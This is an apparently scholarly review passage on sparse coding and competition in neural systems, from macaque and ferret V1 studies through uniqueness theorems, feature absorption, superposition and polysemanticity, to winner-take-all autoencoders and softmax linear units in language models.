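Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 cells in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys movies that imitated the input a cell would receive as the animal looked around a natural scene. The smallest movies covered only the cell's classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus alone can make the cell fire. Larger movies also covered the surrounding area, where stimuli can change the cell's response to what lies inside the field.

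For a cell with response rᵢ to frame i of n frames, they measured lifetime sparseness as

S = [1 − (average of rᵢ)² / (average of rᵢ²)] / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 if the cell responds equally to every frame and 100 per cent if it responds to only one. For example, the responses 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and an average square of 1.5, so S = (1 − 0.67)/0.75 = 44 per cent.

| Movie diameter, in receptive fields | Average lifetime sparseness | Kurtosis of all responses together |
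|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 10.2 |

Cells became more selective as more of the scene was visible. The surroundings reduced responses about 4.5 times as often as they increased them, as one would expect if cells compete to represent an image. Different cells' responses also became less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each cell's responses to a movie as a vector, and the average angle between two cells' vectors rose from 51 to 67 degrees.

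They took the rising kurtosis as evidence that the population response had also become sparser. But this measure pools the responses of all cells to all frames, so it cannot show how many cells are active at once. Shuffling the frames separately for each cell would leave the kurtosis unchanged, even if all the cells had originally fired at the same moments.

The effect was also not specific to natural scenes, since sequences of gratings gave similar values of lifetime sparseness. The experiment tested only how the surroundings affect a mature cell, so it doesn't show whether competition gave the cell its preferred orientation.

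### Sparseness during development and anesthesia

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, found that sparseness in V1 fell with visual experience, whereas one might expect it to increase if V1 learns to make its activity as sparse as possible. They recorded from arrays of 16 electrodes in the V1 of 15 ferrets, from eye opening at about 29 days to adulthood at 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a movie. Because the electrodes recorded simultaneously, the researchers could measure population sparseness as well as lifetime sparseness. Both decreased with age, as did the fraction of channels inactive at any moment. The channels also became more dependent on one another, whereas redundancy reduction would make them less dependent.

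In a second experiment, Berkes and colleagues compared awake rats with the same rats under four levels of anesthesia, which disrupts connections within the cortex and feedback from higher areas but leaves much of the input from the eyes intact. When they weakened the connections between units in a sparse-coding model, its activity became less sparse, because several units responded to the same part of an image. In the rats, by contrast, all three measures of sparseness rose as anesthesia deepened.

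Anesthesia also lowers background firing, which directly affects S. Subtracting 1 from the responses 3, 2, 2 and 1 raises S from 15 to 44 per cent, although the differences between responses stay the same. Lower background firing cannot fully explain the rise in S, however, because the fraction of inactive channels also rose, and adding a constant to every response does not affect that measure.

Zylberberg and DeWeese answered the ferret result with simulations. They started their spiking network with high thresholds and strong inhibition, which made its activity sparser than it would be after learning. Sparseness then decreased while the units developed oriented receptive fields. When the network started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, sparseness increased instead, and the finished network was very similar. In Olshausen and Field's original program, sparseness also rose when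 the initial basis functions were large and fell when they were small.

The direction of change in development is therefore a poor test of whether the adult code is sparse. However, the ferret data count against the stronger idea that V1 continually becomes sparser, and the simulations do not explain the growing dependence between cells or the effect of anesthesia. Over a shorter period, *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2021) found that V1 responses did become sparser, after several days of exposure to a set of images. Cells with low or moderate activity responded less, while highly active cells kept similar responses.

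### How many cells respond to one image

Olshausen and Field themselves estimated in 2005 that about 85 per cent of V1's function remained unexplained. They argued that electrodes tend to pick up large, active cells, that experimenters had relied too heavily on bars and gratings, and that models which fitted responses to these stimuli often predicted responses to natural scenes poorly. They also noted that most models left out the influence of surrounding context.

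Imaging reduces the first two problems because it can record nearly every cell in a small area while the animal looks at photographs. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a protein that glows more brightly when a cell fires. They recorded 1,225 cells in one awake macaque and 982 in another, all in a layer near the surface of V1, and showed each animal 2,250 natural images.

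On average, an image made 6.0 cells in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second respond at more than half their own maximum, or about 0.5 per cent of the cells. A typical cell passed half its maximum for 11 images in the first monkey and 9.3 in the second, or about 0.5 per cent of the images.

When each response is counted only as strong or not, the average fraction of images that a cell responds to strongly must equal the average fraction of cells that respond strongly to an image. This is true of any on/off units, so Tang and colleagues' conclusion that lifetime and population sparseness go together adds no new information. Their new findings are how low this fraction is and that few cells responded strongly to any given image.

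A few strongly responding cells carry a disproportionate share of the information about an image, but the weaker responses of many others also contribute. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen. Using all the responses, it was correct 54 per cent of the time for the first monkey and 38 per cent for the second, compared with 0.04 per cent by chance. Using only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses, it was correct 28 and 21 per cent of the time. To come within 1 per cent of its full performance, it needed the strongest 40 per cent of responses in one monkey and the strongest 30 per cent in the other.

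Some of the cells preferred patterns more complex than an edge. One responded most when the lower rim of a cat's eye crossed its receptive field, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred a particular curve. *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images* (2023) describes a larger project that imaged 1,689 V1 neurons in three macaques shown 30,000 to 50,000 natural images. Its purpose was to check whether earlier studies had found such complex preferences only because they used artificial test patterns.

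### What an oriented cell detects

A cell that is only broadly tuned to each property can still respond to very few images, because several properties must match at once. Suppose it responds to a quarter of all orientations, a quarter of all widths and a tenth of all positions. If these properties vary independently, it responds to 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/10, or about 0.6 per cent, of all edges. As Földiák notes, V1 cells can also be selective for depth, color and length, which makes strong responses rarer still.

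Such a cell is an edge detector only in a loose sense, because a change in its firing rate could come from a change in any of several conditions, such as angle or contrast. Suppose its response is the contrast of a bar multiplied by exp(−d²/800), where d is the difference in degrees between the bar's angle and the cell's preferred angle. A bar at the preferred angle with half the maximum contrast produces a response of 0.50, and a bar 24 degrees away with full contrast produces 0.49. The two bars are hard to distinguish from this cell's response, but a cell with a different preferred angle could respond differently to each.

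Many V1 cells prefer vertical edges, each at its own place and width, so no single cell stands for "vertical". Similarly, many units in a Kohonen map share one orientation. V1 supports the premise about single-unit detectors if the feature is "roughly this kind of edge, roughly here", but not if it is an orientation, a contour or an object.

Olshausen and Field proposed that V1 uses an overcomplete sparse code. If it does, a cell's response to its preferred edge also depends on whether other cells could represent that part of the scene better, so the edge could be present without activating its "detector".

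### Mixed selectivity in higher areas

Cells' preferences are harder to identify in the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area where cells respond to complex shapes and faces. Földiák describes a method in which experimenters find an object that excites a cell, then simplify it step by step to find the simplest pattern that still excites it. The results suggested an alphabet of partial shapes, with a cell for each. But adding other visual features to a cell's preferred pattern could disrupt its response, whereas a reliable detector would keep responding to the pattern. A cell might also have more than one preference, and a search starting from one object would miss the others.

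The responses of cells outside the visual areas can depend on several different variables. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys responded to combinations of what the animal had seen and which memory task it was performing. This mixed selectivity can be useful to the cells that receive the signals.

Let a be 1 if the monkey saw a certain picture and b be 1 if it is performing a certain task, and let both be 0 otherwise. A cell in the next stage should fire if exactly one of them is 1. If its only inputs are one cell for a and one for b, no weighted sum with a threshold can do this. The threshold must be positive for the cell to stay silent when both inputs are 0, and each input alone must exceed it, so the two together would exceed it too. If a third input cell responds to the product ab, the sum a + b − 2ab gives the right answer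 in all four cases.

The third cell could still count as a detector for the combination of picture and task, but its activity does not have to match that combination exactly. Suppose its activity is m = 0.6a + 0.3b − 0.5ab, which matches neither variable nor their combination. The sum 4m − 1.4a − 0.2b then gives exactly the same results. The third cell helps the next stage because it combines the variables nonlinearly, and many different mixtures do this equally well.

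The edge-selective cells of V1 are therefore a poor guide to areas that must combine many variables for flexible use. A population in those areas can represent each variable accurately, and let the next stage make more distinctions, even when no cell is dedicated to a single variable.

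## When competition gives one feature per unit

A unit can be useful without standing for a single variable, but the third premise requires each unit to detect one feature that was really in the data. Independent component analysis guarantees this only if there are no more sources than inputs. A sparse code can have more units than inputs, and separate theorems give the conditions under which its units must match the features that generated the data.

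### When a sparse code is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data of the form y = Aa. The columns of A are the directions of m features, and the vector a holds their strengths, at most k of which are nonzero. There may be more features than inputs. Hillar and Sommer require that two different vectors a, each with at most k nonzero strengths, never produce the same y.

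If the data include enough examples of every combination of k features, there is only one way to describe the data with m units, at most k of them active at a time. Any network that reconstructs all the data within these limits, whatever its learning rule, has therefore learned the true features, apart from their order, sign and scale.

The proof is short when k = 1, because each input is a multiple of one feature's direction and the unit that describes it must have the same direction. Two features cannot share a unit, because the condition on A rules out features whose directions are multiples of each other. With as many units as features, each unit therefore represents exactly one feature. When k = 2, inputs that contain features 1 and 2 fill a plane, inputs that contain features 1 and 3 fill another, and the two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1.

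The data required grows very quickly. Three features out of 64 can occur in 41,664 combinations, and four random examples of each combination are enough, for a total of 166,656 examples. Ten features out of 192 can occur in about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ combinations, more than any dataset could cover.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that far fewer combinations can be enough, even with noise in the data. For each feature, the combinations that contain it must have no other feature in common. Suppose nine features form a 3 by 3 grid, and each input contains the three features of one row or one column. These six of the 84 possible combinations are enough, because a row and a column share only one feature. If the inputs contained only rows, the data would not be enough to separate the features within a row.

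Their theorem also covers networks with more units than features, but it guarantees less. With ten units for the nine features, at least eight features must still have their own unit, and with eleven units, at least seven must. The theorem can cover only a limited number of extra units because, as Harpur warned, a network with enough units can give every distinct input its own unit.

These results concern a unit's activity, but its weights can still look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe a network that learned a sparse code for image patches after random mixing had halved the number of inputs. The learned basis functions looked like noise, but correlating each unit's activity with the original patches revealed the familiar edges.

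### How far features can overlap

The condition on A is very hard to check directly, but there is a simpler one that ensures it. Let μ be the largest overlap, or inner product, between any two feature directions of length 1, ignoring its sign. If at most K features are present at once, the sparse code for every input is unique whenever

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this classical result with a measure of overlap adapted to a network's activity. Under the same condition, the true code has the smallest L1 penalty.

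With three features present at once, the limit is 1/5. If two different codes, each with three active units, produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most six directions that adds up to zero. We can scale this combination so that its largest coefficient is 1. Each of the other directions, of which there are at most five, can cancel at most μ of the direction with that coefficient, so together they can cancel at most 5μ. If μ is below 1/5, they cannot cancel it completely, so two different codes cannot produce the same vector.

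The guarantee fails at exactly 0.2. In five dimensions, six vectors of length 1 can be arranged so that every pair has an inner product of −0.2, and these six add up to zero. If we reverse three of them, the sum of the reversed three equals the sum of the other three. That sum then has two descriptions, each with three units at an activity of 1, so we can't use sparsity or the L1 penalty to choose between them.

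The limit on overlap is 0.33 for two features at once and 0.05 for ten. Overcomplete codes for photographs are unlikely to meet it, because edge detectors at neighboring positions and angles overlap far more than that. In that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that their units are correct, though they may be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A unique code also need not match human concepts. Hu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder units from several language models with the basic meanings in HowNet, an expert-annotated dictionary. About 1 per cent of these meanings had an almost complete match in a single unit, while most needed a combination of more than six units.

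### When B never occurs without A

The uniqueness theorems require features to occur in varied combinations. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has the direction (0, 1), and some inputs contain A alone while others contain both. If every input with B also contains A, Garfinkle and Hillar's condition fails.

Two units could have the basis functions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one for each feature. They could also have (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), one for A and one for the pair. Either set reconstructs all the data with at most two active units, but their L1 penalties differ:

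| Input | Separate units for A and B | Units for A and for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.41 |
| B alone (never occurs) | 1 | 2.41 |

The sparsity penalty favors a unit for the combination of A and B. The other unit's basis function is exactly A, but the unit is inactive whenever B is present, so it detects "A without B", and no unit detects every instance of A. Researchers have measured this effect, which they call feature absorption, in sparse autoencoders.

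B does not have to be completely dependent on A for this to happen. Each input with both features saves 0.59 if there is a unit for the pair, and each input with B alone costs an extra 1.41, because the network must subtract A from the pair. Separate units are therefore cheaper only if B occurs alone at least 41 per cent as often as it occurs with A. (This assumes that A and B are equally strong. If B is more than 1.41 times as strong as A when they occur together, separate units are cheaper for that input.)

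If A and B are independent and each occurs with probability p, B occurs alone with probability p(1 − p) and alongside A with probability p². Separate units then give a lower penalty when p is below 0.71, as they do for independent features that occur in 10 per cent of inputs but not for those that occur in 80 per cent. This agrees with the theory in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), which attributes mixed units to how often features occur together rather than to whether they are correlated. But a network with a spare third unit can have units for A, B and the pair, which lowers the penalty even for rare independent features.

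We can compare this with Rumelhart and Zipser's four word detectors for the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, although their networks had no L1 penalty. If each letter in each position has its own input line, four letter units would represent every pair at a penalty of 2, and four word units would do so at 1.41. An L1 penalty would therefore also favor the word units, but for a different reason. Winner-take-all competition rules out a code with two active letter units in the same group, while L1 only penalizes that code more heavily. In both cases, the units are highly selective and represent combinations of the letters that make up the data.

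### Non-negative activity and energy

A different penalty can align units with features even if the features are not sparse. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied units that cannot have negative activity and have an energy penalty equal to their average squared activity. The ban on negative activity makes some directions different from others, which a squared penalty alone would not do.

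Suppose two independent factors e₁ and e₂ each take all values from −1 to 1 equally often. A unit that carries only e₁ needs a constant of 1 added to its activity to keep it from going negative. Its energy is the variance plus the square of this constant, or 0.33 + 1 = 1.33. A unit that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance, but its lowest value is −1.4, because independent factors can take the values e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1 together. It needs a constant of 1.4, so its energy is 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29. Two units that each carry one factor therefore use 2.67 in total, while two units that mix the factors in these proportions use 4.59.

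Whittington and colleagues proved that, when factors are independent and have equal variances and symmetrical ranges, each unit in the lowest-energy linear code of a given total variance encodes at most one factor. A second theorem extends this to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, provided the mixing directions are perpendicular and equally long and the sum of the squared output weights is fixed. Several units may still encode the same factor.

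The published proof of the second theorem contained an error, and the corrected version applies only to codes linear in the factors. Whittington and colleagues now give a counterexample in which a nonlinear code mixes the factors, reconstructs the data perfectly and uses half the energy of the best linear code. The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. They trained networks with five hidden layers to predict mixtures of six factors. Units in every layer came to represent single factors when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only units in the later layers did when the inputs were the cubes of those mixtures.

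In their shallow linear networks, removing any one of the constraints (non-negative activity, the energy cost or a penalty on the weights) left the factors mixed. Sparsity constraints also failed to separate them, probably because of the shape of the factors' distribution. If activities can be negative, two units that each encode one of these uniformly distributed factors have an average absolute activity of 0.50. Rotating them by 45 degrees lowers the average to 0.47, so the mixture has a lower L1 penalty.

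### The exact condition

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found exactly when the cheapest code of this kind keeps the factors separate, for any dataset and with more units than factors. The network must reconstruct the factors perfectly with linear weights. Let sⱼ be factor j minus its average, with its sign chosen so that it extends at least as far above zero as below. Each unit carries at most one factor if and only if, for every set of weights w,

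(min Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼ wₖ ⟨sⱼ sₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

Each minimum is over the whole dataset, and the angle brackets denote an average. The inequality compares the energy of one mixed unit with that of the separate units that could replace it. Whether it holds depends on the correlations between factors and on which extreme values occur together. If every pair of factors takes all combinations of its extreme values, the inequality always holds, even when the factors are correlated.

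A and B violate this condition, because B never occurs without A. Suppose neither feature, A alone, and both features occur equally often. A unit for "A without B" then has activities of 0, 1 and 0, for an average energy of 0.33. The lowest-energy way to split it into separate units is to have one that is active when A is absent and another that is active when B is present. Each has an average energy of 0.33, so together they use twice as much. Penalizing energy therefore favors the same kind of unit as the L1 penalty did.

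Now suppose B also occurs alone, as often as each of the other three cases. A unit that carries the difference between A and B needs a constant of 1 to avoid going negative when B occurs alone. Its activities are 1, 2, 1 and 0, for an energy of 1.5. Separate units for A and B use 0.5 each, so they now use less energy in total.

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition by training linear networks on many datasets. In one case, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate units to mixed ones. The code is this sensitive because reconstruction must be perfect, so even a very rare combination must remain readable. When they allowed small errors, the best code ignored very rare combinations.

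They also tested nonlinear networks, to which the theorem does not apply. One network received images with a single bright pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred equally often, each hidden unit encoded either the region or the position. Removing combinations of extreme values made the units mix the two. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, even though this changed the data more.

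Another of their simulations shows how an experimenter can mistake a pure unit for a mixed one. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each unit came to represent the position of one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see the units for the third as responding to a mixture of those two.

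### Sharing by accident

All these results describe the best possible code, but training may not reach it. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that two unrelated features can end up on one unit by chance, even when there are units to spare.

They trained a network to reproduce n features through m hidden units, with an L1 penalty of strength λ. Each input contained exactly one feature. Feature i has a vector Wᵢ with one weight for each hidden unit, and the weights start out small and random. Apart from a constant factor and the effects of other features, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

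(1 − |Wᵢ|²) × (size of the weight) − λ

where |Wᵢ| is the length of the vector. The first term makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. If 1 − |Wᵢ|² is 0.1 and λ is 0.02, weights above 0.2 grow and weights below 0.2 shrink. A weight of 0.3 goes up to 0.31 in one step, and a weight of 0.1 goes down to 0.09. As the vector approaches a length of 1, this threshold rises, until only one weight is left. The feature then lies along a single unit's axis.

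The unit that wins a feature is usually the one that started with the largest weight for it. For any two features, the chance that this is the same unit is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them moves to another unit. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the unit has positive activity for one feature and negative activity for the other. The output units respond differently to the two signs, so training does not separate the features. This leaves about n(n − 1)/(4m) shared units.

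With 256 features and 256 units, the formula predicts about 64 shared units. With 4,096 units, 16 times the number of features, it still predicts four. Experiments over this range agreed well with the prediction. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 units.

In this network, the L1 penalty aligns features with the unit axes. Without it, rotating the hidden layer would change nothing. But the penalty does not ensure one feature per unit. Sharing is unusually easy in this setup because no input contains two features and the hidden units, unlike ReLU units, can be negative. If both features of a shared unit occurred together, their activities would cancel and the network would lose both, so training on such inputs would favor separating them. The L1 penalty is also not the only possible cause of sharing, since Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units' activity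 can lead to the same kind.

If the starting weights matter this much, changing the starting point should help. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) trained small networks with no penalty on activity and with biases (the constants added to each unit's input) that started out negative on average. These networks performed the task better than the best network trained with an L1 penalty, and their units were about as specific. An L1 penalty that was too strong harmed performance, and one that was too weak left more polysemantic units.

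### More features than units

If a network represents more features than it has units, some features must share units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a network that had to pass five features, some more important than others, through a two-dimensional layer and then reproduce them using a ReLU at the output.

When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

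The pentagon works only if features rarely occur together. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. If one feature is present with strength 1, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature, though at a strength of 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbors are present, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the output for the absent feature between them is 0.62. After the same steps, only the absent feature has an output above zero. This is consistent with the condition on overlap, since the largest overlap in absolute value, 0.81, is below the limit of 1 for one feature at a time but far above the limit of 0.33 for two.

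If each of the five features occurs in 10 per cent of inputs, a feature that is present has a 34 per cent chance of appearing with at least one other. If each occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Superposition therefore causes less interference when features are rare. The pentagon's layer has no activation function, so its units do not form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues also tested a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which does give it a privileged basis. Its units represented single features when features were common and became polysemantic as features became rarer.

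Later work treats this as an allocation problem. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), each feature takes up some share of the layer's capacity, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so giving one feature its own dimension leaves less for the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

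### Why sparse features and sparse codes conflict

In a layer with too few units, sparse features and a sparse code have opposite effects. Sparse features are rarely present in the input. If each feature becomes ten times rarer, the error from leaving one out falls tenfold, but two independent features occur together 100 times less often. Interference therefore matters less relative to the benefit of storing another feature, and the network stores more features than it has units.

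Competition cannot give each of three features its own unit when there are only two units. The L1 penalty that makes a code sparse pulls features toward the unit axes, and two units with non-negative activations have only two such directions. A third feature must either share an axis with another feature, which makes the two indistinguishable, or lie between the axes and activate both units. If the penalty is strong enough, the network has a lower loss when it leaves the third feature out.

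With enough units, rare features have the opposite effect. Their rarity makes it less likely that a unit for a combination of features will have a lower sparsity penalty than separate units, and sparse coding and independent component analysis use their heavy-tailed distributions to find them. Rare features can therefore lead to single-feature units in a wide layer and polysemantic units in a narrow one.

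A polysemantic unit does not by itself show that a layer has too few units for its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that features sharing a unit by accident look the same when units are examined one at a time, and that showing the layer is too narrow requires recovering more features from it than it has units. Adding units removes a shortage once there are as many units as features, but in Lecomte and colleagues' network, doubling the number of units only halves the number of feature pairs that share a unit by accident.

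## Competition between hidden units in networks trained by backpropagation

The fourth premise of the inference is that modern networks meet the conditions under which older networks learned their detectors. Most modern networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error at the output. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, therefore learn whatever reduces this error. Several research groups have tried making hidden units compete during this training.

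### What changes when the error comes from a task

Rumelhart and Zipser's units learned from the patterns they won, and sparse-coding units learned from the part of an image that the network failed to reconstruct. Under backpropagation, a hidden unit with drive u and activity g(u) changes its weights by

Δw = η x g′(u) Σₖ vₖ eₖ

where η is the learning rate, x is the input to the unit, g′(u) is the slope of its activation function, vₖ is its weight to output k, and eₖ is the target for that output minus its actual value. (This is the form for squared error and a single hidden layer.) The weights change only if a different activity would reduce the error.

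This rule does not penalize a unit for mixing features. For example, if two ReLU units output 2p + q and p + 2q, where p and q are the strengths of two features, the next layer can still recover p exactly. If the task is to report p, every eₖ is then zero, so both units keep their mixed weights.

The next layer learns at the same time as the hidden layer, so it can adapt to whatever directions the hidden layer uses. The activation function still makes the unit axes privileged, but a later layer can read a direction that runs across many units with no extra penalty. Sparse coding penalizes such a direction more because it activates more units.

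Deep hidden layers also lack the controlled input of the older networks. Researchers chose that input and often whitened it, which left little for the units to find except a rotation. A deep hidden layer receives the activities of earlier layers, which keep changing during training and are not usually white. No one has a list of the true features of those activities, so researchers cannot check the units as Földiák checked his against the bars.

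### Blocks of two competing units

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues introduced winner-take-all competition into networks trained by backpropagation in *Compete to Compute* (2013), citing earlier models of competition including those of von der Malsburg and Kohonen. They divided each hidden layer into blocks of two units. In each block, the unit with the larger net input passes it on unchanged, and the other outputs zero. Backpropagation changes only the winner's weights, as in Rumelhart and Zipser's rule.

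If the drives in a block are 3 and 2, the activities are 3 and 0, whereas two ReLU units would both be active. If the drives are −1 and −2, the activities are −1 and 0, whereas two ReLU units would both be silent. One of the two units in each block is therefore active for almost every input, which makes half of the layer active.

This competition did not reduce accuracy. A network with three layers of 500 blocks misclassified 1.28 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The best comparable ReLU network, which switched off random units during training, misclassified 1.30 per cent.

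For each digit, Srivastava and colleagues listed the units that were active for at least 90 per cent of its images. These lists overlapped much less after training than before. Digits that look alike, such as 3 and 8, still shared more units than dissimilar ones, such as 1 and 2.

The division also protected earlier learning. After training on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, the networks were tested again on 0 to 4 with the original output weights. The winner-take-all networks misclassified 6.1 per cent of the images on average, compared with 16.6 per cent for ReLU networks.

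In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) measured how much information lies in which units are active. They reduced each image to a string of ones and zeros that recorded the active units in the last hidden layer, then classified it by finding the training images with the most similar strings. For a winner-take-all network, this method made 154 errors on 10,000 digits, while the network's own output made 142. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gap was wider. The strings gave 43.6 per cent errors, and the network itself gave 34.5 per cent. (That network used maxout, a related rule that passes on only the largest drive in each group.)

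The set of active units thus carries much of the information about an image's class, but a single unit carries little. In blocks of two, each unit is active for half of the images on average. Whether such a unit is active gives at most 1 bit of information, but identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits. Like one of Rumelhart and Zipser's groups of two, each block acts as a feature with two possible values, and the class depends on the combination of many blocks.

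Srivastava and colleagues also describe ReLU networks as locally competitive, because each unit's drive competes with the fixed value 0. But one ReLU unit's drive does not affect whether another unit in its layer is active, so the comparison with 0 is a threshold and not competition between units.

### How the number of active units changes the features

Other descendants of the older models use backpropagation but keep the goal of reconstructing the input. Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced the simplest of these in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. The network calculates every hidden unit's drive, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It reconstructs the input from those k activities, and backpropagation changes only those k units' weights. The network has no other nonlinearity and no penalty.

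With 1,000 units trained on MNIST, the patterns the units learned depended on k. They were small, local fragments when k was 100 and longer pen strokes when k was 40, because each active unit then had to account for more of the digit. When k was 10, the patterns were so large that they no longer divided the digits into parts. A simple classifier using the units' activities had an error rate of 1.54 per cent for k = 40, 1.35 for k = 25 and 2.10 for k = 10.

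The images and the learning rule were the same, so whether a unit detected a fragment, a stroke or something close to a whole digit depended on a number that the designers chose. The number of units had a similar effect in Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments with letters. Here too, a unit's high selectivity does not show that the pattern it detects is a natural part of the data.

The network also learned localized Gabor filters from patches of photographs, with k = 50. This is weak evidence for the effect of competition, because Makhzani and Frey had whitened the patches, and Brito and Gerstner's single units learned edges from whitened patches without competition.

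Keeping the k largest drives is a cruder form of competition than the lateral inhibition in sparse coding. Suppose three units have the patterns A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and an image consists of A at strength 1 and C at strength 0.5. The drives are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. With k = 2, the network keeps A and B and drops C, even though the image contains C and not B. In sparse coding, A's activity would cancel B's drive, leaving only A and C active.

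Makhzani and Frey proved that the k largest drives belong to the right units if kμ is no more than half the ratio of the weakest strength to the strongest, where μ is again the largest overlap between two patterns. For ten equally strong features, this condition requires μ to be at most 0.05. In the example with A, B and C, kμ is 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 0.25.

Small values of k also produced dead units, as in competitive learning. Early in training, a few units came to respond to groups of images, much as in k-means, and the others never became active enough to learn. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with k = 100 and reducing it to 15 over the first half of training.

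To deal with dead units, Makhzani and Frey (2014) imposed lifetime sparseness instead of population sparseness in their next network. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* limits the number of inputs for which each unit is active. The network processes a batch of images together, and each unit keeps only its strongest responses in the batch. With 100 images and a limit of 5 per cent, each unit stays active for five images. Every unit therefore learns from every batch, but nothing directly limits how many units respond to one image. The effect on the units was much the same as before. A loose limit gave local fragments, a stricter one gave longer strokes, and one that was too strict gave patterns that were too global.

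They also built a convolutional version, in which each filter scans the whole image and produces a map of activities. Without a sparsity constraint, each filter was a single point that copied the image, even when the researchers added noise during training. When each map could keep only its largest activity, the filters became useful patterns. When the researchers also limited each filter's lifetime activity, the network learned detectors for corners, circles and blobs from photographs. Competition clearly caused these detectors, since the same network without it learned only to copy the image.

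Makhzani and Frey switched the competition off after training, because the classifier then performed better. Coates and colleagues had found the same with k-means.

### Softmax linear units

Researchers have also built competition into language models to make single units easier to interpret. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, whose hidden layer processes each token separately. A language model's "neurons" are usually the units in these hidden layers.

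In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function, GELU. This is a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies each drive by a factor between 0 and 1, and the factor depends only on that drive. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the factor depends on every drive in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The factors for all the units add up to 1, so a strongly driven unit leaves less for the others. The effect on four units is as follows:

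| Drives | Activities |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

The first two sets of drives are vectors of the same length, but the function preserves the one along a single unit's axis and shrinks the one spread over four units. Elhage and colleagues listed lateral inhibition among the properties that might discourage polysemantic units, and they chose this function partly because it has that property.

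The inhibition resembles the contrast normalization that Willmore and colleagues added to their model of V1, in which each unit's activity falls as the total activity rises. Unlike in sparse coding, the strength of the inhibition does not depend on whether two units represent overlapping patterns, so the units for two unrelated features still weaken each other when both features are present.

SoLU alone seemed to make the units much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. When Elhage and colleagues added layer normalization after SoLU, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size, up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. Layer normalization subtracts the layer's average activity from each unit's activity and divides the result by the standard deviation.

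Evaluators judged 60 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. For each unit, they looked at about 20 passages in which it was strongly active and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of units seemed interpretable with GELU and about 60 per cent with SoLU. One unit responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random characters, and another to numbers that counted people but not other things.

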